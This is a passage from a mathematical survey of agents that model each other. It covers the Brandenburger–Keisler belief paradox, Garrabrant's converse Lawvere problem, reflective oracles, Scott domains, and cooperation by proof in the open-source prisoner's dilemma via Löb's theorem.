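All these versions compare agents by their behaviour. According to *The gate of self-address* (2026), Lawvere's scheme doesn't cover transformations that depend on a program's code, which need a different kind of fixed-point theorem.

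### Two agents with beliefs about each other

Game theorists meet the same problem when they try to list every belief that two players could have about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, present it as a paradox:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. An assumption here is a strongest belief, one that implies all of a person's other beliefs. If Ann does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is right, so she shouldn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't, then the assumption she attributes to him is wrong, so she should believe that it is.

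In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) turn this argument into a fixed-point theorem. Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and in each of his, Bob considers some of Ann's possible. Let P be a set of Bob's states.

- Ann's state x *believes* P if every state that x considers possible is in P.
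- Ann's state x *assumes* P if the states that x considers possible are exactly those in P.

The definitions for Bob are the same with the roles reversed. If Bob has three states, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and Ann considers only b₁ possible, she believes {b₁, b₂} but assumes only {b₁}.

Let p be a property of Ann's states. Suppose that in state x₀, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes p. The basic lemma is that x₀ has property p if and only if, in x₀, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x₀ possible.

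To prove one direction, suppose x₀ has property p, and take any state y that x₀ considers possible. Since y assumes p, it considers possible every state that has p, including x₀. To prove the other direction, suppose x₀ considers y possible and y considers x₀ possible. Since y assumes p, it considers possible only states that have p, so x₀ has p.

A state x of Ann's has property q if, in x, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x possible. By the lemma, x₀ has p exactly when it has q. If p is the property of not having q, then x₀ has q exactly when it doesn't, a contradiction. This choice of p formalizes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

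The required belief is missing in the following small example. Suppose Ann has two states, a₁ and a₂, and considers only b₁ possible in both. Bob considers only a₁ possible in state b₁ and only a₂ possible in state b₂. Then q holds in a₁ but not in a₂, so p holds only in a₂, and Bob assumes p in b₂. But Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob is in b₂.

We can add a state a₃ that does believe this. b₂ considers only a₂ possible, so p now holds in both a₂ and a₃, and b₂ no longer assumes p. If we correct b₂ so that it considers both states possible, q becomes true in a₃ and p becomes false there, and b₂ is wrong again.

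Abramsky and Zvesper reduce all this to one table. Its rows and columns are Ann's states, and the entry for (x, x′) is 1 if Ann, in state x, considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x′ possible. Property q is the diagonal of this table. If Ann, in state x₀, believes that Bob assumes p and considers at least one of Bob's states possible, then row x₀ is exactly p. The two-person paradox is then Lawvere's argument with Bob as an intermediate step.

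The paradox doesn't depend on Ann being able to examine her own beliefs. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares it with the sentence "it is raining and I don't believe it", which is impossible to believe only if believers are consistent and also believe that they have the beliefs they have. In the Brandenburger–Keisler case, consistency is enough, so an agent with no access to its own beliefs would face the same limit.

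### Where the gaps in belief lie

Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model complete for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other player that is expressible in the language and true in at least one state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which allows "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In every model, at least one of six fairly simple statements is true in some state but is one that a player cannot assume. These six include "Bob rules out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

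On their interpretation, an analyst can build a belief model and describe it in first-order logic. If the players can use the same language, there are statements that they can think about but can't assume. Much of what earlier frameworks left to the modeller therefore can't simply be handed to embedded agents.

Players can still *believe* every statement that holds in some state, because a model can give each player enough states to be certain of any single state of the other. A model can also let one player assume every non-empty set of the other's states. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, so three states are enough for Ann. But Bob would then need seven states to assume every non-empty set of Ann's, and Ann would need 127 to do the same for his.

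Adding more agents doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob about Carol, and Carol about Ann. Suppose also that Carol can assume any property of Ann's on some list, and that for each such property p, Bob has a state in which he believes that Carol assumes p. If we go from that state to the states of Carol's that Bob considers possible, and from those to the states of Ann's that Carol considers possible, we reach exactly the states with property p. In this indirect sense, Bob can assume every property on the list.

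Repeating the step gives Ann the same ability, provided she can believe each statement of the form "Bob believes that Carol assumes p". The chain now starts and ends with Ann, so it gives a table on her own states, and the diagonal argument applies. Abramsky and Zvesper prove this for a cycle of any length. They also prove a kind of converse, that a link passes completeness back along a chain exactly when the believing agent in that link can believe every property on a list.

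This result is compositional in the full sense because it derives a property of the whole chain from properties of its links. The condition that leads to the contradiction carries over from each agent to the next.

### Belief models that are complete

Complete models do exist for restricted classes of properties. Abramsky and Zvesper describe each player's state as a strategy together with a type, which fixes the player's beliefs. If S_a and S_b are the players' sets of strategies, the task is to find sets of types T_a and T_b such that

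T_a ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(S_a × T_a).

Here P(X) is the collection of permitted subsets of X, and ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. Each of Ann's types then assumes exactly one permitted set of Bob's states, and every permitted set has a type that assumes it.

One can try to build the types in stages, starting with a single type for each player. At the next stage, a type is a set of the other player's strategies. After that, a type is a set of pairs, each made of a strategy and a type from the previous stage. If each player has two strategies and every subset is permitted, the number of types goes from 1 to 4, then to 2⁸ = 256, and then to 2⁵¹². If every subset were permitted at every stage, the process would never settle, by Cantor's theorem.

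With a suitable restriction on P, it does settle. The result is a final coalgebra, a system into which every other system of the same form maps in exactly one way. Abramsky and Zvesper give three constructions:

- In ordinary sets, the permitted subsets are those smaller than a certain very large infinite size.
- In Stone spaces, a kind of topological space that corresponds to Boolean algebra, they are the closed subsets.
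- In algebraic lattices, a kind of ordered set used in domain theory to describe computation, they are subsets that respect the order in a suitable way.

The players in these models can still hold many beliefs about each other. In the Stone space model, the permitted properties are closed under "and", "or", "for all", "there exists", "believes" and "assumes", but not under negation.

Brandenburger and Keisler, who had built a similar topological model, point out that in any model that is complete for such a language, players can express "Ann considers possible a Bob who considers her possible" but not its negation, which is the property that produced the paradox. The players can hold every belief their language can express, but the language has to leave out one property that the analyst can define.

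A finite agent may not be able to use such a model. Brandenburger and Keisler do show that countably many states are enough if there are countably many strategies, so each state can have a finite label. But having a label isn't enough for the agent to work out what its beliefs imply, so these models don't yet pass the second test, which requires the agent to hold the model itself.

### Composition does not supply the table

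The category of sets has the products, function spaces and evaluation maps needed to state Lawvere's theorem, but it has no complete table with more than one action. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the diagonal is 0 everywhere because the exclusive-or of a bit with itself is 0. Flipping both entries gives 11, one of the two functions that the curried map misses.

The same limit applies to Cartesian frames. If the agent and its environment choose from the same set A, a frame is a table on A × A with worlds as entries. Whenever there are at least two worlds, some function from A to the worlds is missing from the table's rows. Composing, coarsening or dividing such frames does not remove the limit, because even if a larger table includes the missing function, it lacks another.

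Anyone who claims that a framework represents agents reasoning about all agents of their own kind therefore also needs to say which policies the framework permits and how it constructs the table. Bauer, in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, remarks that non-trivial examples are not easy to find, and finds many in a category built around computable functions. Higuchi gives an explicit example in which agents and actions are both sets of natural numbers. The permitted policies are those in which each number in the output can be produced from some finite part of the input, and a larger input can add to the output but never remove anything from it. Every permitted policy has a row in the table. "Do the opposite" isn't permitted, because it would have to remove a number from its output as its input grew.

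## Building a space of agents that take each other as input

Higuchi's agents can't do the opposite of what another agent does, but agents that choose probabilities can do so without contradiction, because the opposite of a probability of 1/2 is also 1/2. A complete table of such agents might therefore be possible, as long as their policies are continuous.

### Garrabrant's problem

Garrabrant (2017) asked in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X onto [0,1]^X. A topological space is a set with a notion of closeness. A continuous function sends close points to close points, and a surjection reaches every element of its target. [0,1]^X is the space of all continuous functions from X to the numbers from 0 to 1.

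X is the set of all agents. Each agent sees one other agent and nothing else, so X is also the set of possible observations. An agent chooses between two actions and can randomise, so its response to another agent is a number in [0,1], the probability that it takes the first action. A policy is a function from X to [0,1], and the surjection sends each agent to its policy.

Policies must be continuous, so that an agent treats similar opponents similarly. The map from agents to policies must also be continuous, so that a small change to an agent makes only a small change to its policy. Without this second condition, an agent could respond continuously to its opponents' policies but not to the opponents themselves. Finally, the map must be surjective, so that the space contains at least one agent for every continuous policy.

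The problem can also be stated as filling in a table whose entry E(a, x) is the response of agent a to agent x. The function E must be continuous, and every continuous policy must appear as a row.

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem doesn't rule out such a table. It implies that if the table exists, every continuous map g from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, which is true anyway. The difference g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in [0,1]. Counting doesn't rule out the table either. A continuous function is determined by its values at the fractions, so there are no more continuous functions from [0,1] to itself than there are points in [0,1].

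Garrabrant also asked because a solution would connect two groups of results about agents that depend on fixed points. Gödel's theorem, Löb's theorem and some proofs of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma follow from Lawvere's argument. The existence of equilibria in games follows from Brouwer's theorem or its generalisations. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point. A solution to the problem would derive the one-dimensional case of this theorem from Lawvere's.

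### Spaces that cannot work

The problem has no solution if the actions are points on a circle, because rotating the circle moves every point. Garrabrant uses this to test proposed solutions, since a construction that would also work for a circle must contain a mistake.

It also has no solution if the map from agents to policies must be a homeomorphism, meaning that each policy belongs to exactly one agent and similar policies belong to similar agents. Sam Eisenstat proved this using Lawvere's argument, which takes a reaction g and finds an agent a for which E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. If the map were a homeomorphism, a would vary continuously with g, and so would the fixed point, which is impossible across all g.

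No method can choose fixed points continuously for all reactions. Suppose a reaction leaves p unchanged between 1/3 and 2/3, raises anything lower to 1/3, and reduces anything higher to 2/3. Adding a small nonzero number t to the result leaves only one fixed point, which is 2/3 + t if t is positive and 1/3 + t if t is negative. As t passes through zero, the reaction changes continuously but the fixed point jumps by 1/3. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2012) shows that requiring a continuous choice is very restrictive for many other spaces too. A surjection avoids this difficulty because several agents can share a policy, and there may be no continuous way to pick one of them.

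X can't be a line, a surface or any other manifold, or a union of countably many manifolds inside Euclidean space. Such a space consists of countably many compact pieces (for subsets of Euclidean space, compact means closed and bounded), and a continuous map sends each piece to a compact set of policies. If we look only at how policies treat a convergent sequence of agents and its limit, every policy in one of these compact sets has policies outside the set arbitrarily close to it. Countably many closed sets with this property can't cover the space of policies, so the map misses some policies.

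A stricter notion of continuity makes the problem harder. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, David Simmons argued that uniform continuity better captures the idea that small changes have small effects. For example, suppose that no agent's responses to two opponents within a distance of 0.01 differ by more than 0.1. If X contains two such opponents, some continuous policy responds to one with 0 and to the other with 1, so no agent has that policy. Another reader defended ordinary continuity, arguing that computable functions are always continuous but not always uniformly continuous.

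McCallum (2020) argues in a preprint that no space X solves the problem if [0,1]^X has the exponential topology. Lawvere's proof constructs the fixed point from the surjection, but proofs of Brouwer's theorem are not constructive. The surjection would therefore have to contain all the information needed to find the fixed points, and McCallum argues that it can't.

McCallum instead uses one set of agents with two topologies. The map from agents to policies uses a finer topology, under which fewer agents count as close, and the policies use a coarser one. This makes it easier for the map to be continuous and harder for the policies, so there are fewer policies to cover, and a continuous surjection exists. The drawback is that two agents can be close as inputs to a policy but far apart when the map assigns them policies. The set of agents is also uncountably large, and McCallum concedes that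 it may be too big for practical use. A smaller version could cover all policies that run in polynomial time, but then the map couldn't be computed in polynomial time, and neither could some of the agents' descriptions.

Few people seem to have checked this work in public. McCallum first announced a solution with a single topology, but withdrew it after the mathematician Alex Mennen pointed out a problem. The comments on Garrabrant's post include that correction but no check of the later impossibility proof. The theorem also doesn't cover every case, because the version of the problem that asks for a table makes sense even for spaces where the exponential topology doesn't exist.

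### The price of continuity

Another comment on Garrabrant's post objects that continuous agents can't play Matching Pennies perfectly. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If the first player sees that its opponent shows heads with probability p, it should always show heads when p is above 1/2 and tails when p is below 1/2. If opponents can vary continuously so that p crosses 1/2, this policy is discontinuous, so no agent in X can follow it.

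The objection is correct, but the loss can be small. Suppose an agent always shows tails when p is below 0.49 and always shows heads when p is above 0.51, with the probability of heads rising linearly in between. If p = 1/2 + d and the agent shows heads with probability 1/2 + e, it wins with probability 1/2 + 2de. When d is positive, the best choice is e = 1/2, which wins with probability 1/2 + d. Between 0.49 and 0.51 the agent has e = 50d, so it falls short of this by d − 100d², which is never more than 0.0025. A steeper rise would make the maximum shortfall smaller. Continuity therefore excludes exact maximisers but allows agents that come as close as we like, at least in this game.

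### Reflective oracles

Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, replaced continuity with computability. The agents are programs, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, which can flip coins and consult the same reflective oracle. This oracle is a randomised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 as a foundation for game theory.

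A question to the oracle consists of a program i, an input n and a fraction p. It asks whether program i outputs 1 on input n with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

- If the probability that the program outputs 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability that the program doesn't output 0 is less than p, the oracle answers "no".

Otherwise, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of "yes". For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the two probabilities in the rules are equal, so the oracle may answer at random only when that probability is exactly p.

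#### The contrarian program

Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". (A standard result in computability theory lets a program refer to its own code.)

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which would make 1 − a equal to 0. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, which would make 1 − a equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so a must be 1/2. The oracle therefore answers with a fair coin flip, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

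How random the oracle's answers must be depends on how programs use them. If the contrarian asks about a threshold of 0.8, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.2. If it asks about 1/2 three times and outputs 1 only when all three answers are "no", each "no" must have a probability of about 0.794, because the cube of that number is about 1/2.

Proving that suitable probabilities exist for every question at once requires Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's to cases where a point maps to a set of points. A list of answer probabilities, one for each question, determines how every program behaves. That behaviour determines whether the rules permit only "yes", only "no", or any mixture of the two for each question, so each list maps to a set of permitted lists. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one list belongs to the set it maps to.

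#### Programs that always answer

A universal program can exist despite the diagonal argument because ordinary programs can run for ever. Eisenstat's main lemma relies instead on the oracle's freedom to randomise. It gives a procedure that turns any program i into one that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The new program is at least as likely as i to output 0, and at least as likely to output 1.

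The new program searches for the probability that the old one outputs 1, starting with the range from 0 to 1. At each step, it queries the oracle on whether the probability is above the midpoint of the current range, then flips a coin. If the answer is "yes", the coin decides whether the program outputs 1 or continues with the upper half of the range. If the answer is "no", the coin decides whether it outputs 0 or continues with the lower half. Each step has an even chance of ending the search, so the program halts with probability 1.

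For example, suppose program i outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The midpoints are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, and the answers alternate between "yes" and "no". The new program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which equals 2/3. If program i never halts, the rules don't constrain the oracle's answer at any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so the new program's behaviour depends on how the oracle answers there.

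#### A complete table

Let E(i, n) be the probability that the new version of program i outputs 1 on input n. Eisenstat's theorem is that every policy a program can carry out with the oracle is a row of the table E. To prove this, suppose program i carries out the policy g, so that it outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). The new version is at least as likely as the original to produce each output. Since the original's two probabilities add up to 1, neither can increase, so row i is exactly g. A program with access to the oracle can also produce every entry of the table, so the agents can run each other.

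Eisenstat also proves a stronger result. For any rule, computable with the oracle, that assigns a policy to each program number, some program has the policy that the rule assigns to its own number. For example, if the rule assigns "cooperate only with program i" to each number i, there is an agent that cooperates only with itself.

These agents can play Matching Pennies perfectly. The first player asks the oracle whether its opponent shows heads with probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the answer is random, but either choice is then equally good. The player's response changes abruptly at 1/2, but this doesn't produce a contradiction because the response depends on more than the opponent's probability. The oracle may answer differently for two opponents that both show heads exactly half the time.

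No ordinary program can calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a second program could use it to estimate E(n, n) to within 0.1, then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This second program would have its own row, and when given its own number it would have to output the opposite of what it outputs, which is impossible. Eisenstat's agents therefore have full access to each other's behaviour only because the oracle, which is more powerful than all of them, supplies the answers. This is a serious weakness on the second test, which requires a model that fits inside the agent.

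The theorem lets one derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's argument, but Eisenstat points out that the derivation is circular, because the proof that the oracle exists uses Kakutani's theorem. The original topological question also remained open. Eisenstat considered the computable version equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about each other. He left for later the task of finding a category that has function spaces and whose arrows are the functions computable with the oracle.

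### A category that contains the table

A category with a similar table now exists, though it was built for a different purpose. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a category with products, function spaces and an internal logic, in which all the real numbers can be listed. In this topos, the natural numbers ℕ map onto [0,1]^ℕ, the space of functions from ℕ to [0,1]. If the natural numbers are the agents, this map is a complete table of randomised policies, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in two lines.

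Simpler candidates fail, including a topos in which everything is computable, perhaps with the help of a fixed oracle. Bauer and Hanson (2026) explain in *Topology in the topos of countable reals* that such a topos always satisfies a principle called countable choice, so Cantor's first proof that no list contains every real number works inside it.

Cantor's proof repeatedly shrinks an interval to build a number that differs from every number on a given list. Suppose the current interval runs from 0 to 1 and the next number on the list is a. The proof can continue in the interval from 0 to 1/5 if a is above 2/5, and in the interval from 4/5 to 1 if a is below 3/5. When a is 1/2, both are allowed, and a program that reads only approximations of a will choose based on the approximation it happens to get.

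Bauer and Hanson use this ambiguity to block the proof. They use many oracles that represent the same list of numbers in different ways. A program counts as computing a number only if it gives the same number with every one of these oracles. Cantor's procedure might go left with one oracle and right with another, so it doesn't compute a single number. The list comes from the mathematician Joseph Miller. If program n computes a number between 0 and 1 in this sense, that number is entry n on the list. Another generalisation of Kakutani's theorem proves that such a list exists, so here too the table inside the category comes from a fixed-point theorem outside it.

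The topos has the limits one would expect from Garrabrant's problem. The natural numbers don't map onto the space of functions from ℕ to a circle, or onto {0,1}^ℕ, because rotating the circle can move every point and flipping a bit always changes it. Every deterministic policy still has an agent, since it is a special case of a randomised one, but no list contains exactly the deterministic policies. In the topos, no function from real numbers to real numbers has a jump, which rules out reactions that switch suddenly at p = 1/2. As of July 2026, it was unknown whether all such functions are continuous.

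The agents in this topos also have to reason in a weaker logic, because the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) fails there. This may be a bigger drawback than the oracle for a modeller who wants to use ordinary mathematics.

### Scott's domains

Long before Garrabrant asked his question, the logician Dana Scott, who founded domain theory, found a space X that is homeomorphic to its own function space X^X, so each element of X is also a function from X to itself. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested using such a space. It would give a surjection from X onto [0,1]^X if there were continuous maps s from [0,1] to X and r from X to [0,1] with r(s(t)) = t for every t. If f maps X onto X^X, the surjection sends each x to the function f(x) followed by r.

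Scott's domains can't supply the map r. Each has a least element, which represents "no answer", and the only open set containing it is the whole space. A continuous map to [0,1] must therefore send every element to the same number as "no answer", so r would be constant.

The approach does work if agents are allowed to give incomplete answers. An agent then responds with an interval that contains the probability, instead of the exact probability. The interval [0,1] gives no information, and a narrower interval gives more. Scott's methods produce a space of agents that matches the space of all continuous policies of this kind, with exactly one agent for each policy.

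Eisenstat's objection to homeomorphisms doesn't apply here, because there is now a continuous way to choose a fixed point. The process starts with the interval [0,1] and narrows it by applying the reaction repeatedly. When t = 0, the earlier reaction leaves probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 unchanged, so the process stops at that interval and never picks a point. When t = 0.01, the lower end rises by 0.01 in each round, so instead of a sudden jump, the interval shrinks to the fixed point 2/3 + 0.01 over more than 30 rounds.

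For the contrarian, the process yields no information, because the opposite of "somewhere between 0 and 1" is again "somewhere between 0 and 1". A fixed point does exist at 1/2, and a reflective oracle would find it. Domains thus need only ordinary computation, but they give an agent no answer in just the cases where agents try to outguess each other.

### Agents that predict themselves

None of these constructions includes learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds learning by extending AIXI, whose guarantees fail when its environment contains another AIXI. In this framework, a universe is a program that writes an agent's actions and observations on a single tape, so one program describes both the agent and its surroundings. A *reflective universal inductor* predicts the next bit on the tape by averaging over all such programs, giving more weight to simpler ones.

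The programs can query an oracle about whether the inductor, given a particular history, assigns a possible next bit a probability above a given threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case its answer can be random. The paper proves that such inductors exist for every suitable choice of weights, but doesn't establish whether each choice allows only one. It also proves that in every universe in the collection, the inductor's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

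This applies even to a universe designed to make the inductor's predictions wrong. Suppose that at every step the universe queries the oracle on whether the inductor gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and then outputs the opposite bit. Any prediction other than 1/2 is then badly wrong. Since the inductor's predictions converge, it must almost surely predict exactly 1/2 from some point on. After that, the oracle's random answers determine the bits.

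The agents use the inductor to predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent that plans one step ahead predicts, for each possible next action, what it would observe and how it would act afterwards. As the inductor learns that the agent plans this way, its predictions of the agent's later actions come to include that planning. Adding one step of planning to those predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. An agent's own actions also give it evidence about similar agents, because a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one that uses two different programs.

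Self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. For any fixed number of planning steps, the paper constructs a case in which the agent never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs. If the number of steps grows without limit and the planning errors shrink to zero, a group of these agents converges to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs nearly match what it observes. But this is a weak condition. Any deterministic policies, however poor, can form such an equilibrium under some set of beliefs, because an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous and so never test that belief.

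The paper develops the same theory with reflective oracles, and the two versions have different costs:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions are about** | The output of any program | The inductor's own predictions |
| **Programs that never answer** | The oracle shares out the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability doesn't count |
| **Questions per output bit** | No limit | A limit that the program sets in advance |
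| **Weights on hypotheses** | Can differ between agents | The same for all agents |
| **Planning** | Can be exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

Unlike AIXI, the agents in both versions can model a world that includes themselves. If they interact in an environment that the permitted programs can describe, the resulting universe is among the hypotheses they consider. Their model of the world still doesn't fit inside them, because the inductor's oracle, like a reflective oracle, can't be replaced by an ordinary program. Their self-knowledge is also limited to behaviour, since the inductor predicts what an agent will do next but doesn't identify the program it is running or its parts.

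### Which constructions are compositional

Scott's domains are fully compositional. Products and function spaces of domains are also domains, and one can build the space of agents in stages using general rules that also work for many other types of system. Bauer and Hanson's topos also has products and function spaces, and its table is an arrow that one can compose with others. But the construction depends on Miller's list, which isn't built from smaller parts. Neither construction describes how agents change over time or exchange signals, so a modeller would have to add interfaces like those of open systems.

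Eisenstat proves that if a reflective oracle makes two functions computable, it also makes their composite computable, as long as the output of the first is a suitable input for the second. Both functions must use the same oracle, and oracles themselves don't compose. If two groups of agents each have their own oracle, neither oracle can be relied on for questions about the other group, because an oracle's rules cover only programs that consult that oracle.

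One can't just merge the two oracles, because they may disagree. For example, a conformist program queries its oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can consistently answer "yes" every time, "no" every time, or according to a fair coin flip, so one group's oracle may answer "yes" and the other's "no". The combined system therefore needs a new oracle, which the old ones don't determine.

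*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a rule for composing agents. The rule merges the programs for several agents and their environment into one program, which passes the outputs of each to the others as inputs. With reflective oracles, the merged program always stays within the permitted class. With the inductor's oracle, it does so if it respects the limits on questions. The reverse isn't always possible, because even if a permitted program generates a whole universe, there may be no permitted program for the agent's policy alone or for the environment alone.

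## Reasoning about a program's code, not only its behaviour

A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program outputs. An agent that can read another agent's source code may also respond to how that code is written, which most categories do not represent. In the category of sets, for example, two programs that sort a list by different methods are the same arrow.

A treatment of programs is *extensional* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and *intensional* if it also depends on the code. Kavvos (2017) points out in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* that there are degrees in between. One can count two programs as equal if they give the same outputs, if they also use similar resources, or only if their texts match. A computer virus that searches files for a pattern of code works at the level of text, regardless of what the files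 do.

### A player that recognises its own code

Suppose two programs read each other's source code and then play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) discuss a program they call CliqueBot, which several game theorists had already proposed. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

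If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player instead submits a program that acts differently, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

Suppose someone adds a comment to CliqueBot's code, and the altered program still compares its opponents with the original text. The two programs act identically against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the altered version. CliqueBot therefore isn't a function from behaviours to actions, because such a function would give the same action for both programs.

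CliqueBot is a function from program texts to actions. It could already be one of Eisenstat's agents, because each of them receives its opponent's program number as input. But those numbers are elements of one object, while the systems a compositional framework joins together are usually arrows, so the framework needs a way to connect an arrow with its code.

CliqueBot also cooperates poorly, since two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other. Running the opponent to see what it does is no better, because two programs that both do this simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues instead had programs search for proofs about each other.

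### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Its statements and proofs can be coded as numbers, so it can express facts about its own proofs. Let □P be the statement that Peano arithmetic proves P. Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" looks harmless. Peano arithmetic proves that 0 isn't 1, so when P is "0 = 1", □P → P means that "0 = 1" has no proof, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove "0 = 1". So it can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

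The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own code:

1. Choose a sentence ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, provides one.
2. If Peano arithmetic proves ψ, then by step 1 it also proves □ψ → P.
3. If Peano arithmetic proves ψ, it can check that proof, so it also proves □ψ. Together with step 2, this means that it proves P. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □P.
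4. By assumption, it proves □P → P. It therefore proves □ψ → P.
5. The statement □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so Peano arithmetic has now proved ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves P.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, both proof searches succeed and both programs cooperate, even though making each one's cooperation depend on a proof of the other's might seem circular. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this.

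Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. It therefore proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, Peano arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
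5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

Both programs find a proof and cooperate. The argument uses the code only in step 1, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems share enough of the reasoning above. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

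The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, then both defect. The proof uses the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although defecting would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent for this second proof. It needs this assumption to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that requires ruling out a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

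#### How much these programs depend on code

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever Peano arithmetic proves that those opponents always act alike. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent.

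But two agents can act alike even if Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. One example is an agent that cooperates with everyone if Peano arithmetic is consistent and defects against everyone if it isn't. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this agent acts exactly like CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against this agent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. FairBot's choice therefore doesn't depend only on its opponent's behaviour either, although FairBot ignores far more of the opponent's code than CliqueBot does.

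Code can also matter when two programs provably have the same behaviour. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two have the same policy. Yet a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot. JustBot cooperates with this program because the program provably cooperates with FairBot, but the program defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's. Describing an agent by its policy alone therefore leaves out facts that affect its payoff.

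Modal agents do compose well in one respect. Each has a formula specifying what it needs to prove, and the formulas of two modal agents, together with those of the simpler agents they refer to, determine what the two do when they meet. Barasz and colleagues wrote a computer program to work out such matches. Peano arithmetic proves that each agent's action is equivalent to a statement derived from these formulas, so an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic could use much the same method. But determining whether that statement is true can require a further assumption. For example, proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent would also have to establish that its opponent's code implements a particular formula, which can be difficult.

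### Proof searches with a limit

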